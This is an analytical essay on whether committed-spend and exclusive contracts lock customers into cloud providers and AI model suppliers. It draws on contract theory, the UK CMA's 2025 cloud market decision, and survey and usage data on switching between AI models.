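Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that a customer will not agree to buy only from one supplier unless that supplier pays it to, and that the supplier usually cannot afford to. For example, if exclusivity let a supplier charge a monopoly price, its profit might rise by $60 while the customer lost $80. The customer's loss is larger because the higher price also leads it to forgo some services it would otherwise have bought. The supplier would have to pay at least $80 to gain $60. On this view, if customers sign exclusive contracts anyway, the contracts must have some other benefit.

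Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton replied in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) that the rival can pay instead. Suppose a customer values a service at $100 and the current supplier can produce it for $50. A rival may appear later, with costs equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

Without a contract, the rival enters if its costs are below $50, which happens half the time, and competition brings the price down to $50. Otherwise the customer pays $100, so the average price is $75.

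The supplier now offers a contract at $75, with a penalty of $50 if the customer leaves. The customer is no worse off, so it has no reason to refuse. But a rival must now charge $25 or less to win the customer, since the customer must also pay the penalty. The chance of entry falls from a half to a quarter. Rivals with costs between $25 and $50 stay out, although they could serve the customer more cheaply than the incumbent. The incumbent's expected profit rises from $25 to $31.25, and all of the increase comes out of what the rival would have earned.

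Committed-spend agreements allow customers to buy elsewhere, but losing a discount for doing so can act as a penalty. *Exclusive dealing in decentralized markets* (2018), on the website of Norway's competition authority, quotes a group of European economists who compared a rebate to an "entry fee" that the newcomer pays.

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) offers another reply, which does not need a penalty. It describes a market of 100 customers in which a rival needs at least 15 to cover its costs. If 86 sign exclusive contracts, only 14 remain and the rival stays out. A customer that expects the others to sign also expects no rival to appear, so it loses nothing by signing, and the supplier need not pay it. The argument depends on those expectations, since customers would all be better off if they could agree among themselves to refuse. It also depends on the rival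 needing more customers to cover its costs, which could be true of a small cloud provider but is hard to believe of Google.

Suppose that a rival with costs of $40 appears after Aghion and Bolton's customer has signed. The penalty keeps the rival out, but the customer and the incumbent could both gain by lowering the penalty and sharing the $10 saving. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, show that allowing this renegotiation is enough to remove Aghion and Bolton's result, but that the result returns once the model also includes investment. These findings are relevant to the cloud because customers such as Snap do renegotiate.

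Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, study markets in which no single customer determines whether a rival enters. A supplier in such a market can profitably use fees for leaving to keep out even a much more efficient rival, and banning those fees helps customers. By contrast, Martimort, Pouyet and Tregouet, in *Contracts as a barrier to entry*, find that a supplier that doesn't know how much a customer values its service has some reason to welcome a rival, because the chance to leave helps the supplier sort its customers. That changes if the rival has enough bargaining power to keep part of the gains.

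The Chicago objection therefore still rules out the simple story in which a supplier causes harm merely by insisting on exclusivity. Anyone who claims harm has to explain, with evidence, who bears the cost of getting the customer to agree, such as a rival, other customers or the customer itself at a later date.

### What the contracts may do for customers

The most obvious benefit is a lower price. A customer that would have stayed anyway gains from a 10% discount, at least until the discount weakens the rivals that would have kept later prices down.

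*Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services* (Bergemann and Wang, 2025) shows why a provider would offer such contracts even with no rival to exclude. In its model, a monopolist sells to customers that have only a rough idea of how much they will need. The monopolist profits most by offering a choice of contracts, with lower unit prices for larger commitments. Customers that expect to need a lot choose the large commitments, and so reveal their forecasts. In one example, the customer with the highest forecast pays only the provider's cost for each extra unit, on top of a large fixed payment. A customer in the middle of the range pays 1.5 times cost, and one a quarter of the way up pays 2.5 times. According to the paper, commitments benefit customers with high forecasts at the expense of those with low ones.

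A provider would offer bigger discounts for bigger spending commitments whether or not it intended to exclude rivals, so the structure of the contracts is not evidence of that intent.

A commitment can also help customers that are short of cash. A start-up might get the same low unit price by paying a large fee upfront, but raising that money is expensive. Committing to spend over several years lets it pay out of later revenue. Bergemann and Wang find that when paying early costs the customer extra, a committed-spend contract is also best for the provider.

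Cloud providers told the CMA that commitments make demand easier to forecast and so help them plan investment. This is plausible, since they must order chips and build data centres well ahead of demand. Bergemann and Wang also mention better capacity planning as a benefit, but their model does not test it. The provider in the model uses forecasts only to sort customers, and its costs do not depend on those forecasts. A commitment that can be spent on any service also gives the provider little information about which services the customer will want. A reservation for AI capacity is more useful for deciding how many AI chips to buy.

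The last benefit is avoiding a double profit margin. When two companies with market power each supply part of a product, each adds its own margin, and the total price can be higher than a single monopolist would charge. Augustin Cournot described the problem in 1838. Suppose a service costs nothing to run and would sell 12 units if it were free, with sales falling by one unit for each dollar of price. If a cloud provider and a model developer set their prices separately, each charges $4, so the customer pays $8 and they sell four units, for a combined profit of $32. A single seller would charge $6, sell six units and earn $36.

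A cloud provider that sells its own model, or agrees on the final price with the developer, can remove the extra margin. But the saving is large only if the developer's margin was large. If models are easy to swap, as in the lock-in argument, competition has already reduced that margin, and this defence of bundling is much weaker.

Bergemann and Wang add a competitive spot market to their model, where customers can buy any amount when they need it, at a uniform price and without a commitment. Customers with high forecasts then get a better deal on their commitments, because they could buy on the spot market instead. Bergemann and Wang suggest that regulators might do more good by keeping such markets healthy than by restricting commitments. They also warn that a provider that runs the spot market would often profit by making it worse. For AI, the closest equivalent is inference sold by the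 token, without a commitment, by several competing suppliers.

### What has to be measured

The same contract can pass savings on to customers or keep out a better supplier, depending on a few factors. The CMA starts with how much of the market the agreements cover and whether they influence where customers run their workloads. If few customers have such agreements, or if customers choose a cloud for other reasons, the details of the discounts hardly matter.

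The formula uses three numbers, which must all come from the same customers: the discount rate, the share of demand that is sticky, and the commitment as a proportion of expected spending. Averages could hide a group of customers who have committed all their expected spending, even if an average discount of 10% and an average commitment of 70% look harmless together. Future spending also matters, because a customer whose needs grow fast will outgrow its commitment unless it keeps signing larger ones.

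Whether a rival can offer the required discount depends on its costs. A supplier that can run a model for 40 cents per dollar of list price could cover its costs at a 50% discount, while one with costs of 70 cents could not. If there are economies of scale, losing contestable customers may also raise a rival's costs on everything else it sells. The length of the contract determines how long the rival must wait for another chance to compete.

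Customers' opinions are a poor substitute for these figures. The CMA expected most customers to like their agreements even if the agreements were harming competition, because each customer sees its own discount but not the effect on the market. Nor does a customer's use of a second cloud show that its commitment has no effect on competition. A customer that has committed 90% of its spending to one provider and gives 10% to another might have given the second provider 20% without the commitment.

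Finally, judging the agreements requires an estimate of what prices would be without them. If providers would offer the same discounts without conditions, the conditions only restrict customers. But if providers would withdraw the discounts, banning the agreements could raise prices for customers who never meant to leave.

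## What the UK regulator found in company data

The CMA had access to most of the figures that public contracts leave out. Ofcom referred the UK cloud market to it in October 2023, and the CMA published its final decision on 31 July 2025. During the investigation, it collected customer lists from AWS, Microsoft and Google, contract records with discounts and profit margins, and internal papers about negotiations with 30 customers. It also commissioned Jigsaw Research to interview customers, and its staff rebuilt an economic analysis that AWS had submitted in its own defence. The CMA blacked out many of the numbers in the published documents, so readers can follow the method and see the results but can't repeat the calculations.

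### Few customers leave, and most use one cloud

Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year, according to the CMA. Many customers think the costs of moving, or of using a second cloud, outweigh the benefits. A low switching rate could mean that customers are satisfied or that they are locked in, so the CMA also looked at how many firms use more than one cloud.

The CMA's *Appendix I* explains how the regulator counted customers that use more than one cloud. The CMA compared the three providers' customer lists, using software to match identical and near-identical names, such as "Company A" and "Company A LTD". A firm counted as multi-cloud if it spent at least $1,000 a year with each of two providers. On this measure, 7.5% of customers were multi-cloud in 2023, up from 6.8% in 2020. Those customers accounted for 40.8% of all spending.

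The two percentages are far apart because customers who spend more are much more likely to use several clouds. About 2% of customers spending under $10,000 a year did so, compared with 50–60% of those spending over $20 million.

The 40.8% includes everything those firms spend, most of which goes to one provider, so it is not the share of the market that is open to competition. A firm with two clouds typically gives about 80% of its spending to the main one. Among firms spending over $20 million, the main provider's share was 85%. At those rates, second and third clouds received roughly 8% of all spending, or less.

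The count has errors in both directions. It misses firms that appear under unrelated names, and it includes groups whose subsidiaries use different clouds that never exchange data. The CMA treats the results as a guide to general scale, not as precise estimates.

AWS's economists disputed an earlier version of this work, arguing that multi-cloud use is low "only for the smallest of customers" and that AWS had evidence of customers switching when they wanted to. The final version's breakdown by customer size supports the point about small customers, but it doesn't show that large customers divide their spending in a way that puts much pressure on the main provider.

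AWS also argued that its tender records showed customers did not see themselves as locked in, because most of the tenders it took part in between 2009 and 2021 came from firms that already used its cloud. The CMA gave this evidence little weight. Most customers don't hold competitive tenders for cloud services, and a firm that sees its current provider as the only credible choice has no reason to hold one. AWS's records therefore overrepresent customers who were willing to move.

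### Profits above the cost of capital

The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS have for years earned returns on their cloud businesses "substantially above their cost of capital", which is the return investors require to fund a business of that kind. In the simplest model of switching costs, suppliers compete so hard for new customers that they give away all the profit they will later make from them. Years of high returns suggest that this has not happened in the cloud.

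They don't identify the cause, though. The CMA mainly blames concentration and barriers to entry, such as the cost of data centres, and says that obstacles to switching make the harm worse. *Appendix E Profitability analysis* also examines global profits, so the result is not specific to Britain. The CMA calculated that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year, out of the £10.5 billion they spent in 2024. It used the 5% figure as an illustration, not as an estimate of how much too high prices are.

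### Can a rival beat the discounts?

In its 2024 response to the CMA's working paper on committed-spend agreements, AWS called the idea of "sticky" demand ill-defined and complained that the CMA had not applied a proper empirical test. AWS offered its own test, and the CMA adapted it. The CMA's *Appendix U*, in the version that accompanied the provisional findings of January 2025, sets out the steps:

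1. The CMA took agreements that UK customers had signed with AWS between April 2017 and September 2023. It left out small commitments, and public bodies that buy under a collective deal with the government.
2. From these it estimated how AWS's discount rises with the size of the commitment and the length of the contract.
3. It then simulated growth in each customer's demand, from 10% to 150% of the existing commitment, in steps of one percentage point. It assumed that the customer could not move any of its existing commitment and could place all of the growth with a rival.
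4. For each step it calculated the discount a rival would need to offer to win the growth.
5. It compared that discount with the rival's profit margin. Some of the simulated rivals were as profitable as AWS and others were considerably less so.

The third step sets the sticky share of demand, which is the part a customer can't move. A customer can move only its new demand, so if its demand grows by 10%, 91% of the new total is sticky. At 150% growth, the sticky share falls to 40%.

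The real discounts are secret, so this invented example shows how the fourth step works. A customer has committed to buy $10 million of AWS services, at list prices, in return for a 10% discount, and now needs another $4 million of services. If it commits the full $14 million to AWS, its discount rises to 11% on everything and it pays $12.46 million. If it buys the extra services from a rival, it still pays AWS $9 million for the original ones. To match AWS's price, the rival must sell the $4 million of services for $3.46 million, a discount of 13.5%. If the customer needed only $1 million more and AWS still raised the discount to 11%, the rival would have to offer 21%.

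A rival can offer a 13.5% discount much more easily than the 50% needed in the earlier example of a firm moving its inference. That firm broke its commitment and lost its whole discount, whereas the customer in the CMA's simulation still meets its old commitment and gives up only an increase in its discount from 10% to 11%.

The rival could not profitably win the growth in 1.61% of cases under the least favourable assumptions, and in 0.03% under the most favourable. The CMA also checked whether a rival would make more money by taking only the part of the growth that the customer leaves uncommitted, which it can win without compensating the customer. This was true in 0.2% to 4% of cases.

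The CMA therefore found in its final decision that the agreements are widespread and can influence where customers place their work, but that providers "can profitably compete against these". It concluded that the agreements do not harm competition in their current form and application. It reached a similar view of cloud credits, but said they could harm competition if they grew or changed in scope.

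### How much weight the result can bear

The CMA's test is the strongest evidence against the lock-in argument's claim about contracts. It uses real discounts and margins, and the CMA made it harder for AWS to pass by including less profitable rivals and by checking whether they would want to compete for all of the growth.

But 1.61% is an average over 141 levels of growth, and the failures cluster at the lowest ones. If every contract failed the test at growth of 10% and 11% and passed at every other level, the average failure rate would be about 1.4%. The actual pattern is blacked out. According to the surrounding text, a much less profitable rival could not compete for "a significant share" of the agreements below some level of growth.

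The CMA found that low growth is no more likely than high growth in the foreseeable future. It based this on how much customers raised their commitments at renewal and how fast their spending grew from year to year. UK cloud spending has grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, and a customer that kept up that pace for three years would increase its spending by 120%. The reassurance would therefore weaken if market growth slowed. It also depends on how AWS structures its discounts. If the discount in the invented case rose to 15% instead of 11%, the rival would have to offer 27.5%. The CMA acknowledges this weakness but thinks the discounts would have to change materially to alter its finding.

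The simulation also assumes that existing work stays with its current provider, so it shows that a rival can compete for a customer's next application but does not show that the customer can move its old ones. Nor does it cover customers who need less than they committed to buy. The CMA's *Appendix V* compares spending with commitments on completed contracts and finds that some customers of both AWS and Microsoft spent less than their minimum. The proportions are redacted, so we don't know how many firms were in the same position as the customer that was $1 million short.

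In the Jigsaw interviews, some customers said they used certain cloud services only to meet a spending target. Others had moved more applications to the cloud than they otherwise would have.

The shortest AWS agreements lasted under two years and the longest six to eight, while the longest Microsoft agreements lasted eight to ten. The CMA points out that even short agreements can have the effect of long ones if customers keep renewing them.

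### Why the finding also covers Microsoft

The CMA did not run the simulation on Microsoft's contracts. Microsoft negotiates its discounts case by case, so the regulator could not work out a discount schedule to predict what a growing customer would receive. Many of Microsoft's records also lacked the size of the commitment, and some lacked the discount or the length of the contract. The CMA could use only about half of the completed Microsoft contracts to compare spending with commitments.

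The CMA extended the result because the two companies' agreements looked alike on average. The typical commitment, contract length and discount were similar, and discounts rose with commitments in a similar way. Renewals also brought similar increases. The CMA mentions a difference in the average discount on very large commitments, but did not think it serious enough to change its view.

That inference is reasonable but weaker than a test. The result of the simulation depends on how steeply the discount rises for a particular customer, and individually negotiated deals could produce steep rises for a few customers without making the averages look unusual. The finding on AWS deserves more confidence than the one on Microsoft.

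### Technical barriers and egress fees

The CMA concluded that technical and commercial barriers "lock customers into their initial choice of provider", and that this weakens competition. It did not attribute this lock-in to customers' spending commitments.

The technical barriers come mostly from differences in features and interfaces, which make the clouds' services hard to compare, substitute or combine. Staff who know one cloud lack some of the skills for another, data takes time to travel between clouds, and providers don't explain well enough how to get around these problems. The insurer's access rules, which its staff wrote in AWS's format, are one example of a technical barrier. The CMA was still looking into identity systems in November 2026, when its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) announced a call for evidence on how developers use them.

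Egress fees were the main commercial barrier. They weigh most on smaller customers and on those that store a lot of data relative to their total spending. They also give providers less reason to pursue each other's customers. Providers can point out that customers spend little on these fees, but the CMA's *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* explains why that proves little: if the fees put customers off moving their data, few customers will ever pay them. (AWS and Microsoft have since lowered some of the charges.)

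### Microsoft's software on other companies' clouds

Many firms run Microsoft software, such as the Windows Server operating system and the SQL Server database, on rented machines. They can rent these machines from Azure, or from AWS or Google Cloud if Microsoft licenses the software to Amazon or Google. Microsoft therefore competes with AWS and Google for cloud customers while also supplying both rivals with software that some of those customers can't do without.

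The CMA found that AWS and Google can pay Microsoft more for some of these products than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm pays $100 for a database licence and $100 for computing on Azure. If Microsoft charges AWS $120 for the same licence, AWS must sell its computing for $80 to match the total of $200. If that computing costs AWS $85 to provide, it would lose money at that price. AWS would therefore lose the customer even if it were the more efficient supplier, with Azure's computing costing $90 to provide.

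Microsoft did not make some products available to AWS and Google through their licensing agreements. In most cases, customers that already owned licences for these products could not use them on either company's cloud.

The CMA supports its conclusion that this harms competition with several pieces of evidence, none decisive alone. AWS and Google pass on at least part of the extra cost, and customers generally see them as more expensive than Microsoft for this software. Their estimated profit margins on services that include it are "consistent with" partial foreclosure, meaning that Microsoft's terms leave them able to compete, but less effectively, though the CMA says the margins are not conclusive. Customers also use some of the products disproportionately on Azure. This may be partly because some expect Microsoft's software to run best on Microsoft's cloud, but the CMA thought the difference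 was too large for licensing to have played no part.

This mechanism does not depend on a spending commitment. A firm that has never signed an agreement with Azure faces the same prices and can avoid them only by giving up the software. The mechanism also divides the three hyperscalers, because it harms AWS and Google. In its *Actions on cloud and business software* of March 2026, the CMA reported no material progress on the problem, and it has since proposed giving itself powers over Microsoft's business software.

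### Objections from both sides

CISPE (2025), a trade body for European cloud companies, complained that the CMA's final report treats the matter as a dispute between hyperscalers and largely ignores the potential of local providers. It also objected that the CMA recommended further investigation of AWS and Microsoft but not of Google, which is far larger than any European provider.

The CMA left Google out because the company held only 5–10% of the market and because action against Amazon and Microsoft would directly help most UK customers and change conditions for everyone else. Google has since gained market share worldwide, and if the UK has followed the same trend, leaving it out is harder to defend.

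Small companies also said that government buyers favour the largest cloud providers. According to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*, some argued that public bodies don't put contracts out to tender fairly, and that the biggest providers have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft appear to lead in the public sector about as much as they do elsewhere. It noted that procurement policy already calls for competitive tenders, and asked the government to keep monitoring the results.

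In its decision on committed spending, the CMA simulated rivals that earn lower margins than AWS, but it redacted how low those margins went. A small British cloud company therefore can't tell whether any of the simulated rivals resembles it. The decision also says that larger providers have lower average costs, so a small firm might be unable to match a discount that Google could.

The International Center for Law & Economics argued that market shares are at best a starting point and that the proposed remedies were disproportionate. In *Perfect is the enemy of good*, the GWU Competition Lab asks whether the regulator risked intervening too much in pursuit of a "more perfect" market. Microsoft said the decision "misses the mark again" in a market with record investment and rapid, AI-driven change, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*.

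Besides market shares, the CMA cited years of high returns, the cost of entry and the leaders' position in winning new customers. Critics of intervention have a better argument in two other findings: prices rose for some services but fell for others, and customers praised the providers' quality and innovation. The CMA accepts both points but argues that a more competitive market would do better still, which is difficult to prove.

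In its response to the provisional decision, AWS argued that the market is much wider than the cloud, because less than 15% of IT spending goes on cloud services. Firms that still run their own machines probably restrain the prices that providers offer to new customers. They have much less effect on the prices offered to a firm that moved to the cloud years ago and has closed its data centre, especially since large customers negotiate their own terms.

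### What AI has changed since the decision

In July 2025 the CMA wrote that AI was "yet to materially alter" competition in the cloud. The three hyperscalers still earned a relatively small part of their revenue from selling access to AI models. AI played a limited role in customers' choice of provider and led to little extra demand for other cloud services. The specialised computing that AI needs went mainly to a few customers, most of them model developers. The CMA expected AI to matter more over time but would not predict which of the three would benefit.

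That description has quickly become dated. Synergy Research Group reports 55% growth in the worldwide market, nearly twice the rate the CMA recorded in the UK, and Google's gains suggest that the ranking of the three companies is less settled than it looked. But the CMA's forecast on concentration has held up, since their combined share has barely fallen.

The effect on the committed-spend finding is less clear. Faster growth should help rivals, because the simulated rivals did best where customers' demand grew most. But the AWS contracts in the data end in September 2023, before most firms were buying AI models through a cloud account. If AWS now offers steeper discounts on AI, or negotiates them separately, as the consultancy Redress Compliance reports for Bedrock, the old figures can't show whether a rival could match them.

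AI may also make it easier to leave a cloud provider. AWS and Microsoft have introduced AI agents that help move applications out of customers' own data centres, and the CMA expects such agents to later help with moves between clouds. It also expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree". If they do, they would weaken the technical barriers that the CMA considered harmful, even if the contracts stayed the same.

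### How quickly firms say they could leave

Surveys from late 2026 suggest that most firms are not ready to leave their cloud provider quickly. In one by Futurum Research, only 2.9% of enterprises could move critical workloads to another provider within 30 days of being cut off (Blake, 2026, *Cloud Cutoff Would Paralyze 97% of IT Teams, Study Finds*). *Futurum Research study* (Lo, 2026) presented the results on the blog of Red Hat, which sells software for running applications on several clouds and so benefits when firms worry about depending on a single cloud.

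That result depends heavily on the 30-day limit. A firm that needed six weeks would count among the 97%, and the question was about an emergency, not a planned move to a cheaper supplier. In another survey, which *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* (Woollacott, 2026) covered in November, most respondents said that migrating would take weeks or months. Despite the article's headline, a few months is short compared with a three- or five-year contract. The two results are compatible, because a firm that needs two months to migrate would count in both groups.

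The CMA had examined surveys of this kind during its investigation and distrusted them. According to its *Appendix C Quantitative surveys*, answers can depend heavily on who in a company responds, and an online survey gives little assurance that the right person did. One example is a 2026 study by Civo, a British cloud company that competes with the hyperscalers, which found that 15% of UK businesses had moved from a US provider to a domestic one, as reported in Heaton (2026), *The sovereignty tax*. At the switching rate the CMA found in company records, under 1% a year, that would have taken more than 15 years. Civo's respondents may have counted moving a single application, or the sample may have attracted firms that already wanted to leave.

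## What usage data and surveys show about switching models

Replacing an AI model is usually less work than leaving a cloud, but it is seldom as quick as assumed in the lock-in argument. Software can do most of the mechanical work. The amount of non-mechanical work depends on how closely a firm has fitted its application to one model.

### What changes when the model changes

If the insurer wants to replace Claude in its claims application with another developer's model, an engineer may need only minutes to give the application a new web address to call and a new key, the secret code that identifies the insurer's account.

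The standing instructions may then need rewriting, and the engineers must rerun their tests, for example on past claims questions with answers the claims staff have approved. Lawyers and security staff have to read the new developer's terms and check how long the developer keeps customers' data. If the application lets the model look up policies or open a case file, someone must check that the new model uses those tools correctly.

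Some firms also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), and that training doesn't carry over to a replacement. Agents, which are applications that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, may have saved notes from earlier work that the new model must be able to use.

| Step | Can a shared interface or routing service remove it? |
|---|---|
| New address and key | Almost entirely |
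| Rewriting prompts | No |
| Repeating tests | No, though it makes side-by-side trials easier |
| Safety and legal review | Only the part about accounts and billing |
| Tool connections | It can translate formats, but engineers must still check behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | No |
| Agent memory | No |

OpenRouter, the best-known routing service, offers hundreds of models through one interface. To switch models, a developer changes the model's name in the request, and OpenRouter deals with the separate suppliers. It can also choose among sellers of the same model by price and speed, or use a second model if the first is unavailable. It charges 5.5% on the credits that customers buy, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Bedrock does part of the same job for the models it sells, and many firms run their own gateway, software that sits between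 their applications and the model suppliers.

The most direct evidence of how much work switching takes is an October 2026 survey, which Marshall (2026) reported for the technology site VentureBeat in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*. The survey asked people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a working application during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. About 47% said yes. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% of those who had switched, or about 6% of all respondents, called it almost effortless.

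The new model did as well as the old one or better in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, performance dropped, and the company either had to rework the application or went back to the original model.

The survey question didn't distinguish moving to a newer version of the same model from moving to a rival's model, so the answers don't measure the effort of changing supplier. The survey also counted weeks but not the number of engineers involved. Switching could be harder than the answers suggest, because companies that expected difficulty may never have tried it. Each answer covers only one application, and a large company may have dozens.

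Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the document-management company Box, told Marshall that the choice among the leading models matters less than the harness, which is the code that gives a model its instructions and controls its tools. On that view, the leading models are nearly interchangeable, unlike the applications around them.

Companies' decisions about fine-tuning fit the theory that customers partly choose their own switching costs. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for an agent that helps shoppers, then decided to do less fine-tuning, partly because it would have to repeat the work for every new model. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the same shift away from fine-tuning among large companies, which now rely more on prompts and on routing tasks to different models.

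### Prompts written for another model

Several experiments have measured how well a prompt works on a model it was not written for. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used 400 questions from a reading test in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another. Models given a prompt tuned for a different model scored an average of 1.4 percentage points below their own baselines.

This is weaker evidence for interchangeable models than it sounds, because only about 90% of the individual answers stayed the same and most of the changes cancelled out in the average. An insurer's application could get the same overall score while giving wrong answers about burst pipes that it used to get right, and its staff would find out only by repeating the tests.

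The 1.4-point figure also excludes any gains from tuning the prompt for the new model. A firm that had spent months improving its instructions for Claude would also lose the benefit of that work when it switched, unless it did the work again for the new model.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts on 559 chess puzzles. Prompts tuned for one model raised another's accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings, lowered it in 16 and left it unchanged in two. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%. Reusing a prompt on a different model can therefore help, but a firm can't know in advance whether it will.

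Earlier research was more pessimistic. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises findings that a prompt optimised for one model is not the best for another, and that format changes that don't affect meaning can move models by up to eight places in a ranking. The best templates don't carry over even between models of the same family. If so, a firm that stays with one supplier may still need new prompts, for example when it moves to a newer Claude. Lock-in depends on how much more it costs to switch to a rival than to upgrade with the same supplier, since the firm would have to retest either way. None of these experiments measures that difference.

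### How buyers respond to price

If customers see two models as interchangeable, a small price cut on one should win much of the other's business. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. A 10% price cut raises use by about 5% at an elasticity of −0.5 and by about 50% at −5. Close substitutes should have elasticities far below −1.

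*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. It concluded that the market was not yet a commodity market. But the elasticity estimate comes from comparing different models, and the best models tend to be both expensive and popular. This hides much of the effect of price, so the true elasticity is almost certainly larger in magnitude.

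Demirer and colleagues handle this problem better. They collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website and compared companies selling the same open model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. They found an elasticity of −0.55 across all models and sellers on a given day, and −1.08 across sellers of the same model. The second figure becomes −1.11 after allowing for lasting differences between sellers and daily swings in each model's popularity.

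The last two estimates describe customers moving between sellers of the same model, so they can't show how many would leave Claude for GPT. Moving between models is harder, and customers probably respond less to a price cut on a model across all its sellers.

Even between sellers of the same model, a 10% price cut brought only about 11% more use. This may be partly because some sellers are faster than others or have spare capacity. The figure may overstate how much customers themselves respond to price, since OpenRouter's software often picks the seller for them, partly by price. It also covers only day-to-day reactions, and a firm may need months to act on a lower price.

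Demirer and colleagues called these estimates preliminary. Three of the four economists had posts at Microsoft or Amazon, though the paper says its views don't necessarily reflect those of either company. The later journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, omits the elasticities from its abstract.

Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores on standard tests, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Evidently, many users either got something from closed models that the tests didn't measure or didn't think the saving was worth the trouble of switching.

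More recent figures show a faster shift. Databricks, a data and AI company, publishes an index of traffic through the gateway its customers use. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share of tokens going to open-weight models rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. The price gap had existed long before then, so better open models or better routing software are more likely causes than price alone.

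Open models' share of tokens overstates their share of suppliers' income. In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending on AI, they account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending.

### What happens when a new model comes out

Demirer and colleagues also tracked usage for 20 days before and after several model launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet's users likewise came mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, seemed to attract new use and draw little from existing models.

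These comparisons can't rule out that something else changed in the same weeks. But Claude customers clearly did upgrade quickly and stay with the supplier.

Leadership on OpenRouter changed a great deal during 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of all use, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place among developers at some point in the year.

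OpenRouter's customers are a poor sample of the firms that the lock-in argument is about, though. Most build apps, and many are young companies. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent use and role-play for about 15%. These customers have also chosen to pay for a service whose main attraction is easy switching. A bank that has committed to spending heavily on Azure has less reason to use OpenRouter, since credits bought there presumably don't count towards that commitment.

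To study more established firms, Demirer and colleagues used Microsoft's records of model use on Azure. The share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave one model over 90% of their use, which suggests that they were trying out the others. However, OpenAI's models were the only widely used closed models on Azure at the time, so a firm using two models may have been using two versions of GPT.

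The Databricks index covers business customers and several suppliers, which makes it a useful third view. Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went from 7.2% to 38% of the tokens on closed models in six weeks that autumn. OpenAI had been gaining ground before that. (AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, and no person reads them before publication, so the details need some caution.)

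Price can't have driven that shift. On Databricks' own coding test, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each completed 89% of the tasks, but Opus cost $1.62 per task, about 32 times Luna's $0.05. Customers still moved to Opus in large numbers. This resembles the finding on open models that buyers can switch models within weeks, but a lower price often isn't what motivates them.

Gateway traffic shows which models receive tokens, but not why. A programmer can move a lot of tokens by picking a different model from a menu, with no engineering work, whereas the insurer's claims application needs weeks of tests before it can switch. The index combines the tokens moved by both kinds of switch.

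### Few firms change supplier, but shares move quickly

Surveys of buyers make model suppliers look much harder to leave. In mid-2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and start-ups. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to newer models from the same supplier, 23% had not changed models, and only 11% had switched supplier. Menlo described switching as "relatively easy, but increasingly rare".

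In the same report, OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic led with 32% and Google had 20%. Menlo disclosed that it owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenRouter, which give it an interest in Anthropic's success and in the idea that customers use many models.

The two findings are consistent because the market was growing quickly. Menlo estimated that businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. If businesses place new projects with a new supplier and leave old ones where they are, the old supplier's share can halve even if it loses no customers.

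In Menlo's newer figures, Anthropic's share of spending on model access rose from 40% to 55% between 2025 and 2026 and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Total business spending on using AI grew 5.4 times over the same period. The rough calculation in the table assumes that spending on model access grew at the same rate, and sets the 2025 total at $100.

| Supplier | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
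|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 | $297 | $257 |
| OpenAI | $27 | $167 | $140 |
| Google | $21 | $49 | $28 |
| Others | $12 | $27 | $15 |

On these figures, Google lost more than half its share while its sales more than doubled. Its sales would have fallen only if the market had grown to less than 2.3 times its earlier size. The growth rate is uncertain because Menlo Ventures (2025) had earlier put total AI spending in 2025 at $37 billion, while the newer report starts from $33 billion, but growth is well above 2.3 times from either base.

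Some customers may have moved their applications from Google to Claude while others spent much more on Gemini. Even so, the shift in shares is weak evidence that switching is easy. The low switching rate is equally weak evidence that suppliers are safe, because a supplier that keeps its old projects but wins few new ones will soon have a small share of a market growing this fast.

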